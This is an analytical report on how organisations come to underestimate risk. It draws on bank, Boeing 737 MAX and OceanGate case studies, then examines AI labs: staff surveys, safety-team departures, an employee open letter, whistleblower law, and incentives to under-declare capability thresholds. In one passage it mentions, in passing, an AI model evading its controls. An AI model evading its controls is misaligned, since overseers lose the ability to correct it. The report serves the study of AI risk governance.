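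There is also good evidence that incentives were distorted and that people shared the same errors. Pay encouraged corporate lenders to think about revenue more than risk. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2004 that HBOS's risk management generally worked well, and the FSA then relaxed the bank's capital requirement. The Parliamentary Commission, in a passage quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2013), called the board "a model of self-delusion", which suggests sincere error rather than deceit. The evidence for selection comes from what HBOS looked for in its executives and how it filled its risk posts, but nobody compared the risk estimates of the people it promoted with those of the people it passed over.

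### Banks where risk managers had more power

To find out whether weak risk managers lead to losses, researchers also need to look at banks that did not fail. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American banking companies. They built an index of the standing of each company's risk managers from six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
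- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. Tail risk was about 11% lower at companies that scored one standard deviation higher. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method.

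Every company in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, so merely having one could not explain the differences between them that year. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a later study of banks legally required to create the post, raises the possibility that some treated the requirement as a mere nuisance.

The index measures risk managers' influence rather than risk estimates. A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also give its risk managers more power, even if that power doesn't reduce its risk-taking. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not entirely explain their results, but they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

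They also found that banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores in the following years and did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did. A large loss had apparently not given risk managers more power.

The evidence on whether investors rewarded weak controls is mixed. Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between the index and share returns outside the crisis years. If the market had been punishing caution, banks with powerful risk managers should have had lower returns in those years. But *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2010) found that the large banks that performed best in the crisis had earned shareholders lower returns in 2006 than those that performed worst. The best performers had also borrowed less relative to their capital.

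High borrowing need not mean a low risk estimate. A bank could also borrow heavily because it tolerated more risk or expected the government to pay for a rescue. Beltratti and Stulz also did not find that poor governance had made the crisis worse. The safer banks were hard to identify in advance. Stulz (2012) reports that they had looked no less risky than the others on some conventional measures in 2006, and that their shares had been more volatile for reasons specific to each bank. They differed in having more shareholders' money to absorb losses.

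### What bankers did with their own money

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) examined what bankers did with their own homes to test the common assumption that Wall Street knew the American housing boom would end badly and kept selling mortgage investments for the fees. If they did, that would be incentive distortion, because the bankers would have stated a lower estimate of the risk than the one they held.

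They took 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages into investments, from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. Using public records, they compared the managers' property deals with those of 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. Managers who foresaw a crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. The contrast was sharpest in 2005:

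| Transactions per 100 homeowners, 2005 | Securitisation managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjustment for age and homes already owned, the difference in purchases between the managers and the analysts was statistically significant, but the difference between the managers and the lawyers was not. The gap between the managers and the analysts was even larger in Southern California, where the boom was bigger than in New York. Compared with keeping the homes each group started with, trading between 2000 and 2010 cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts.

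The differences among the managers are the most relevant to selection. Those who worked for firms that issued mortgage investments did about 6 points worse on their own homes than those who worked for investors. Managers at the firms whose shares fell most in the crisis did almost 7 points worse than those at the firms that held up best. These managers seem to have been sincere, since a cynical seller would have protected his own savings. The most optimistic of them seem to have worked at the firms that did worst in the crisis.

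Optimistic firms may have attracted optimistic people, which would be selection. Colleagues may instead have persuaded one another, or people may have come to believe what their work required. Property records can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show what the managers believed before they were hired.

Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of the study "somewhat flimsy". As its title suggests, someone can expect prices to fall and still want a bigger house. Cheng and colleagues tried to allow for this by focusing on second homes and upgrades, and by comparing the managers with finance analysts whose incomes had also risen. But the researchers could not see whether a manager had bet against housing in other ways. A manager could also have trusted prices in his own suburb while knowing that many of the loans he packaged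 would go bad.

The study is therefore evidence that these managers did not expect a general crash, but they may still have knowingly sold bad loans. Cheng and colleagues also leave open whether anyone could have identified the bubble from the information available. If nobody could, the managers were wrong about the risk but no more optimistic than the evidence warranted.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. The following summer American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for years, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Boeing set aside the idea of an all-new aircraft and fitted new engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. It told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the new model, the MAX. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per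 aircraft if regulators required such training, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee.

The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on a flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019, until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

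Boeing had assessed the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so it graded the hazard in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The grade mattered because American rules do not allow a single failure to have catastrophic results. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would trigger. The pilots in both crashes had to deal with several alarms at once.

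Boeing had evidence that the assumption was unsafe. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing did not report this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

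Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, gave a different warning in 2018. He urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Production continued, and Pierson retired early. However, the NTSB did not attribute either crash to the problems he described.

None of these people seems to have lost a job for doubting MCAS, and there is no sign that Boeing replaced worried engineers with calmer ones. The evidence for distorted incentives is much stronger. The promise about training gave everyone on the programme a reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work on the FAA's behalf perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing and the FAA also shared an error, because FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react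 quickly.

Boeing's low estimate of the danger from MCAS helped it compete only indirectly. Airlines wanted an aircraft that was available soon and needed little training, and a "catastrophic" grade could have delayed the MAX and increased the training required. Airlines bought the MAX in large numbers without knowing how Boeing had graded MCAS, and most did not know that MCAS existed. Airbus still sold more of its rival aircraft, the A320neo.

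### OceanGate's Titan

OceanGate, a small American company, charged up to $250,000 a person for dives to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. The hull of its submersible, Titan, was made largely of carbon fibre, which is lighter than the usual titanium or steel but had little track record at such depths. On June 18, 2023, Titan imploded and killed all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive, who was piloting it.

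In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report that listed safety problems with the company's submersible, Titan, and questioned its hull. OceanGate fired him within days. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he dropped the complaint after they settled. According to Ben Taub's 2023 account in *The New Yorker*, chief executive Stockton Rush then asked the finance director, whose background was in accounting, to become chief pilot. She soon found another job. Tony Nissen, the engineering director, testified that OceanGate fired him in 2019 after he refused to let Titan go to the Titanic.

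The US Coast Guard reported in August 2025 that the deaths were preventable, and that OceanGate had used firings and the threat of them to discourage staff and contractors from raising safety concerns. After a loud bang on a dive in 2022, the hull's sensors recorded a change in its behaviour, but the company did not investigate properly and kept diving.

OceanGate is the clearest case of a firm removing people who saw more danger. Shared error explains little, because more than three dozen specialists signed a letter in 2018 warning that the company's approach could end in catastrophe. Incentives played some part, since the company was short of money and, according to a former engineering director, asked staff to go without pay for periods in 2023. But Rush risked his own life on every dive he piloted. As with the bankers who bought second homes, it is hard to believe he privately expected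 the worst, though he may also have had an unusual tolerance for danger.

Competition played little part in Rush's case. He filtered his staff, but no board or market had picked him over more cautious candidates, because he had started the company himself. His approach also did not defeat that of a careful rival, Triton Submarines, which by 2019 had built a titanium submersible that passed independent certification and reached the deepest point of every ocean.

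### What a list of disasters leaves out

HBOS, Boeing and OceanGate are well documented because they suffered disasters, so they are a biased sample. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 firms overruled a serious safety warning in the past decade, and that ten of the 1,000 then suffered disasters purely by chance. Investigators would find an overruled warning at about nine of the ten. Each report would make overruling the warning look like a cause of the disaster, even though it made no difference to the risk. Similarly, if most successful firms have optimistic leaders, most firms that suffer disasters will have them too.

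Such a list also omits optimists who were right. American rules used to keep twin-engine airliners generally within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. Boeing, which had a great deal to gain commercially, and several airlines argued that modern engines were reliable enough for longer routes over water. The head of the FAA in the early 1980s was strongly opposed, but the agency relaxed the rule in 1985, and twin-engine jets now fly most ocean routes with an excellent safety record. Boeing's lower estimate of the risk turned out to be correct, but if one of those early flights had ditched in the Atlantic, the story would now sound much like that of the MAX.

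Cautious firms can also get into trouble. Lloyds TSB had a reputation as one of Britain's more conservative banks until it took over HBOS in January 2009. Losses on HBOS's loans then contributed to the British government owning about 43% of the combined group. Other cautious firms disappear without an inquiry. For example, a bank that refused to lend against expensive property in 2004 might have lost its customers and sold itself to a bolder rival two years later.

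Leaving out optimistic firms that succeeded makes low risk estimates look more dangerous than they are, but leaving out cautious firms that lost their customers hides the process that the hypothesis describes. A fair test would follow every firm in an industry from before the danger became apparent, record what its leaders believed, and see which firms grew. The studies of banks come closest, but they measured borrowing and the standing of risk managers, not beliefs. Their results are also less dramatic than the story of HBOS, because weak risk management went with larger losses but brought shareholders no clear advantage in normal years.

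### How flying became safer despite competition

Airlines have competed hard for decades, often on thin profits, and flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 the figure was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. In the United States, safety continued to improve after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. Financial pressure still had some effect, though other forces outweighed it. In a 1990 study of American airlines, the economist Nancy Rose found that lower profits tended to precede higher accident rates, particularly at smaller carriers.

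One is the amount of feedback. Airlines operate roughly 40 million flights a year. If every aircraft had a fault that caused one crash per million flights, there would be about 40 crashes a year, and nobody could go on believing that the risk was one in 100 million. Five releases of an AI model without an accident are too few to tell those two levels of risk apart.

Airlines also learn from near misses, including their competitors'. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential system through which pilots and others can report incidents, with some protection from penalties if the error was unintentional.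 This makes it less risky to report honestly and lets every airline learn from one crew's near miss. Public investigators also publish the causes of crashes, so the lessons are available to every airline.

Airlines also lose money when their mistakes cause crashes. They face claims from victims' families, and Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that an airline's share price fell after crashes that were its fault, but not after other crashes. Pilots have an even stronger reason to speak up, because they are on board.

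The MAX came from this same industry. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Boeing lost billions of dollars and dismissed its chief executive. The long record of earlier 737s offered little protection because none of those aircraft had MCAS in this form. A new design starts with almost no feedback from service, and it took two crashes to overturn Boeing's estimate of the risk.

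## Who joins, rises and leaves at AI labs, and what do they believe?

No study has followed the staff of AI labs through their careers and recorded their risk estimates. The evidence consists of surveys of AI researchers in general, public resignations, a petition and remarks by a few employees. Almost half of OpenAI's long-term safety researchers left within a few months in 2024, but several prominent people who left joined or founded rival labs. Some of the most senior people in the industry also say the danger is high.

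### Who goes into AI

People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that researchers therefore tend to predict human-level AI too early. In the predictions it analyses, people working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers, although greater expertise might also explain the gap. This optimism is about speed and can go with either a high or a low risk estimate, since someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years has more reason both to want to build it and to fear it.

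If industry selected for low risk estimates, researchers at companies should give lower ones than researchers at universities. The largest survey to compare them is Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, or roughly 15%, took part. The survey included a question on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5% in both industry and academia.

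The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task was slightly higher among researchers in industry (12.75%) than in academia (10%). But the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both groups.

The 15% response rate could have biased the results, since worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think the effect was small: the invitation did not mention risk, the researchers paid people to take part, and respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. A bigger weakness of the comparison for this report is that "industry" covers anyone at a company who publishes research, and frontier developers employ only some of them. Many people also answer such questions in round numbers, so medians may not show a modest difference between groups.

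Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked a much smaller sample more specific questions. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Participants rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
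| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were a little less worried than academics on three of these statements and a little more worried on the other. Industry respondents made up only about 16% of the sample, or fewer than 20 people, so chance could easily produce gaps of this size. Together, the two surveys give little sign that industry as a whole attracts people with low risk estimates, but they cannot rule it out for a particular lab.

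### Why safety researchers see more danger

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far larger in Field's survey, but the safety group contained only about ten people, most of whom had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship for people working on AI safety. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to apply for such a fellowship. Selection of this kind raises the average estimate among the people who know most about the risk.

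Field suggests instead that people who know the safety literature worry more because of what they have learned. Only 15% of participants familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short articles, three of them warnings about powerful technology, and found no significant change in their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result doesn't support the idea that knowledge causes the worry. The same doubt applies to Grace and colleagues' finding that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%.

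Self-selection can produce much larger differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees of a Harvard event on the subject gave an average risk estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. Part of the difference may come from different question wording and from progress in AI between the two surveys.

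Both kinds of selection can operate inside one company. In the earlier example, nine candidates have estimates from 2% to 18%, and their average of 10% is correct. Suppose the four least worried join a lab's product teams and the four most worried join its safety team. Estimates would average 5% on the product teams and 15% on the safety team, but 10% across the company, so a survey of all staff would show no bias. The company would still act on an estimate that is too low if it chose its leaders from the product teams, or too high if it chose them from the safety team.

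Nobody has counted the candidates who refuse lab jobs because of AI risk, so Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who posts as leogao, could only guess at their number. Other people join because they are worried about the risk. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, points out that a lab offers safety researchers the most advanced models to study, ample resources and a good position to raise the alarm. This is why he finds their departures so significant.

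### The departures from OpenAI

The most consequential departure came early, when a group of OpenAI staff led by Dario Amodei left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic has since presented itself as the more safety-minded company. The departure probably lowered the average risk estimate at OpenAI. It also put people who were worried about AI in charge of a company that became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

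In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Under pressure from staff and investors, the board reinstated Altman after five days, and the board members most concerned with safety lost their seats.

Whatever the motives behind it, the change in the board's membership looks like selection at the very top, since the people who lost power were more worried than those who kept it. The dispute itself may have had little to do with risk estimates. According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The employees also had a financial motive, because many were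 about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman. He and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

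Only one count of these departures includes the size of the original group. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of AGI and that about 16 remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" as the company moved towards products. The figure is one former employee's estimate, and nobody has published the turnover in comparable teams. Some of those who stayed continued similar work elsewhere in the company.

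| Who left OpenAI | When | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | By 2021 | Founded Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Independent forecasting of AI's future |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, another AI developer |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman, a co-founder | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines, another AI developer |

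Most of these people moved to another developer or started one. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce noncompete agreements, so a worried researcher can leave a lab without leaving the industry. This sorts people between companies by how worried they are, but doesn't necessarily lower the average level of worry in the industry.

How much such departures change a company's risk estimate depends on the leavers' influence. If 14 researchers who put the risk at 30% leave a company of 2,000 people whose average estimate is 5%, the average falls only to 4.8%. But suppose ten people make the company's decisions, and their average estimate is 10%. If two of them who each put the risk at 30% leave, and their successors each put it at 5%, the group's average falls to 5%.

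OpenAI replaced Sutskever as chief scientist with Jakub Pachocki, who should be less worried than Sutskever was if the company was selecting for low risk estimates. But in September 2026 Pachocki called it risky to race towards AI that builds its own successors, and favoured binding rules to slow all the companies down. His views may have changed since his appointment in 2024, and nobody outside the company knows what estimate he held then.

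Salib concludes from the departures that either OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously or the people who left were deluded. He doubts that their work had become obsolete, because Leike and Sutskever could have moved to well-paid jobs making AI more capable. But people can also leave because they lost an argument about priorities, even if everyone agrees on the size of the risk. If critics such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are right that safety researchers exaggerate the danger, the departures made OpenAI's average risk estimate more accurate.

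### Resignations since 2025

The departures continued, and included one from Anthropic. Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left after four years. He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and called the race a very risky gamble (Nolan 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). A year later Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in his resignation letter, which CNN (2026) found vague about his reasons, that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

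Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. He was 27 and had worked for three years on training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

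Coxon's account is unusual because he had seen both companies from inside. If he is right, they have different problems. People at OpenAI estimate the risk as low, or at least give it little thought, while people at Anthropic estimate it as high but continue because of the relative-safety belief.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he was leaving the industry altogether. Unlike Leike's move to Anthropic, his exit left frontier developers as a group with one fewer worried employee.

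The next month David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

A series of departures like this doesn't show that labs lose worried people faster than others. Researchers would need to compare the departure rate in each group. People who resign with strong warnings announce it and reporters cover them, while someone who leaves because the work is dull attracts no notice. Staff turnover in the industry is also high. By February 2026 half the founders of Elon Musk's company xAI had left. In June Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes an intensifying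 war for talent.

### Are senior staff more worried or less?

Two of Coxon's senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

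If Marks is right, either promotion does not favour people with low risk estimates or something else outweighs that effect. Senior staff may have seen more alarming evidence. They may also have joined earlier, when few people would have chosen to work at a small lab unless they had a strong interest in the dangers of AI. In that case, promotion could still favour the less worried members of each intake, while the early recruits kept the average risk estimate among senior staff high. The pattern would reverse as the company grew and filled senior posts from later intakes.

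Two months later, Mills (2026) reported contrary evidence in *Scoop*, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Several employees of frontier developers said that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and six days later Amodei announced the pause in general releases. He is unlikely to have done that if he was unaware of the danger, although pressure from worried staff could have prompted it.

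The two accounts may be about different people. Marks and Hubinger are senior researchers, while Mills's sources complained about executives, who make the final decisions. The accounts may also concern estimates of different risks. A chief executive can believe that AI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and still think that next month's model is safe enough to release. An engineer who has watched that model evade its controls will think the executive is out of touch, whatever overall risk the executive cites in interviews.

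The average risk estimate across labs also depends on how much influence each lab has. Suppose estimates average 10% among junior staff and 20% among senior staff at one lab, and 2% and 4% at another. Marks's rule holds at both. If the two labs have equal influence, the average among senior staff is 12%. If the second lab grows until it has three-quarters of the influence, that average falls to 8%, even though nobody has changed their mind and each lab still promotes its more worried people.

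None of these statements can settle the question. Marks gave no figures. Two dozen sources would be less than 0.2% of the two companies' roughly 16,000 employees, and people who talk to reporters are likely to be unhappy with their employers. Hubinger's case shows that someone with a high estimate can lead a safety team at Anthropic, but we can't infer the typical manager's estimate from his. He also works in a field that attracts worried people, at a company founded by worried people. An anonymous survey that recorded each person's rank, team and estimate would be far more informative, especially if the labs repeated it every year and published the response rates.

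### How responsible employees can make up an irresponsible company

A company may not act cautiously even if a survey finds worried people at every level. Suppose ten engineers all want to delay a dangerous release. They could stop it by all refusing to work on it, but if only one refuses, the company replaces her and loses a week. None of them knows what the others would do, so each keeps working. The company then acts as if the risk were low, though none of the ten believes it is. It can make this more likely by hiring people who rarely object, or by letting only one isolated team see the evidence of danger.

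In an online discussion of this argument, Gao could name only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such concerns: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher who lost his job in 2024. Gao thought the circumstances were complicated, and said most of the other worried people who left had felt unhappy or sidelined and chose to go. Another participant saw little difference, arguing that a company that deters worried candidates and sidelines worried staff is filtering them out even if it never fires any.

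A third participant thought the argument overlooked employees who support a risky decision because of the relative-safety belief. If most staff think this way, there is no hidden majority for caution, and helping staff coordinate would not stop the release.

A lab can select for low risk estimates without a written policy, because a vague requirement such as "culture fit" can have the same effect. But if someone who finds no evidence of a filter simply assumes that it is less visible, no evidence could ever count against the hypothesis. This is a good reason to prefer predictions that can fail, such as that worried staff leave sooner than equally able colleagues in the same team.

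### Dissent that stayed inside

Many worried employees stay at the labs. On July 28, 2026, staff of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research. It did not call for an immediate slowdown.

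Published counts of the signatures differ because people kept adding their names. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the count on the first day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives the count a day later, and by August 2 Willison (2026) quoted a total of 1,324.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a breakdown by company from the first evening, with employee numbers estimated from LinkedIn.

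| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. This is consistent with worried people having gathered at Anthropic. But Amodei signed, so his employees risked little by signing too, and some may have felt they should.

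The signatories also include at least four of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta AI's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. It therefore fits Marks's claim about rank better than the complaint that executives are out of touch, and is poor evidence of a rebellion against management. According to thezvi, the best-known people signed at a much higher rate than staff in general, but the organisers seem to have focused on them.

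The wording also let people with very different risk estimates sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that it played down the danger. Some signatories dissented more clearly in their personal comments. Gao described a "deadly race", and Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both still worked at a company that was training more powerful models.

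John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing. He said the statement helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. The ten engineers lacked this common knowledge. Each signatory can now see who else is worried, which makes it easier to act together later. The 90% or more who did not sign may have disagreed, preferred to stay out of public arguments, or never seen the statement.

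### Shares, exit agreements and the law

Labs pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest gradually, meaning that employees earn them by staying. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff had to stay six months before any shares vested. He left two months before that point and received none, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. He argued that having no Anthropic shares made him more credible, since he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of the company's technology to raise its value.

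The market price of the shares gives an employee only a weak reason to keep quiet. Suppose she has $5 million in shares, half of them unvested. A public warning that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost her $50,000, but losing her job would cost her $2.5 million. The risk of losing unvested shares encourages worried employees to stay longer and say less, which distorts the estimates they state. Once the shares have vested and she can sell them, the same wealth makes it easier to resign. A lab may therefore lose its worried veterans soon after its shares become easy to sell, while worried newcomers stay until their own shares vest.

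In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares too if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, and said that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI then removed it, released most former employees from their promises, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Until then, former employees' silence was not evidence that they had left without concerns.

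Money can also affect what people believe. Kokotajlo told Goldman that which views seem reasonable inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on the incentives its members face. He was not surprised that labs conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". This incentive distortion of people's estimates would make a lab more optimistic even if no worried employee ever left.

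Ordinary whistleblower laws offer limited help because they mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and building a dangerous AI model may be legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in June 2024. They asked the companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

California addressed part of the problem with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, the general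 whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

The California act's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might fall outside it. The protection is for reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, which is different from posting a warning to millions of people online. A general belief that the industry is moving too fast may also not count as a specific danger. The act makes it easier for a worried safety assessor to speak up and stay, but an assessor whom the lab quietly passes over for promotion would struggle to prove why.

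## Do safety frameworks make it costly to report high risk?

Even a safety assessor with full legal protection works for a company that may lose a great deal of money if the assessment is alarming. Once a lab declares that a model has reached a capability threshold, it may have to hold the model back until stronger safeguards are ready. The lab itself usually decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and a stricter framework gives it more to gain from deciding that the model has not.

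This is incentive distortion rather than selection, but outsiders can't easily tell the two apart because both produce a series of low ratings.

### What it costs to declare a threshold reached

Suppose a lab has a new model that may have reached a threshold. Declaring it reached would delay the release by three months and cost the lab $2 billion. If the model really has reached the threshold and the lab releases it without the extra safeguards, there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion. Let *P* be the probability, on the available evidence, that the model has reached the threshold. If the safeguards would remove the danger, society gains from a declaration when

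*P* × $10 billion > $2 billion,

or when *P* is above 20%. But the lab would not pay for all the damage, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If it would bear a quarter, its own expected loss is $2.5 billion, and it gains from a declaration only when *P* is above 80%. Anywhere between 20% and 80%, "not reached" is the better answer for the lab and the worse one for everybody else.

This can affect the rating even if nobody lies. Evidence about a new model is often ambiguous, and a manager who hopes for "not reached" may accept a reassuring test at once but ask staff to repeat an alarming one.

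The conflict shrinks if declaring becomes cheaper. If the lab has already built the safeguards and a declaration costs only $200 million, the two cut-off points fall to 2% and 8%. Labs should therefore be more willing to declare that they have reached a threshold when the safeguards it requires are already in place.

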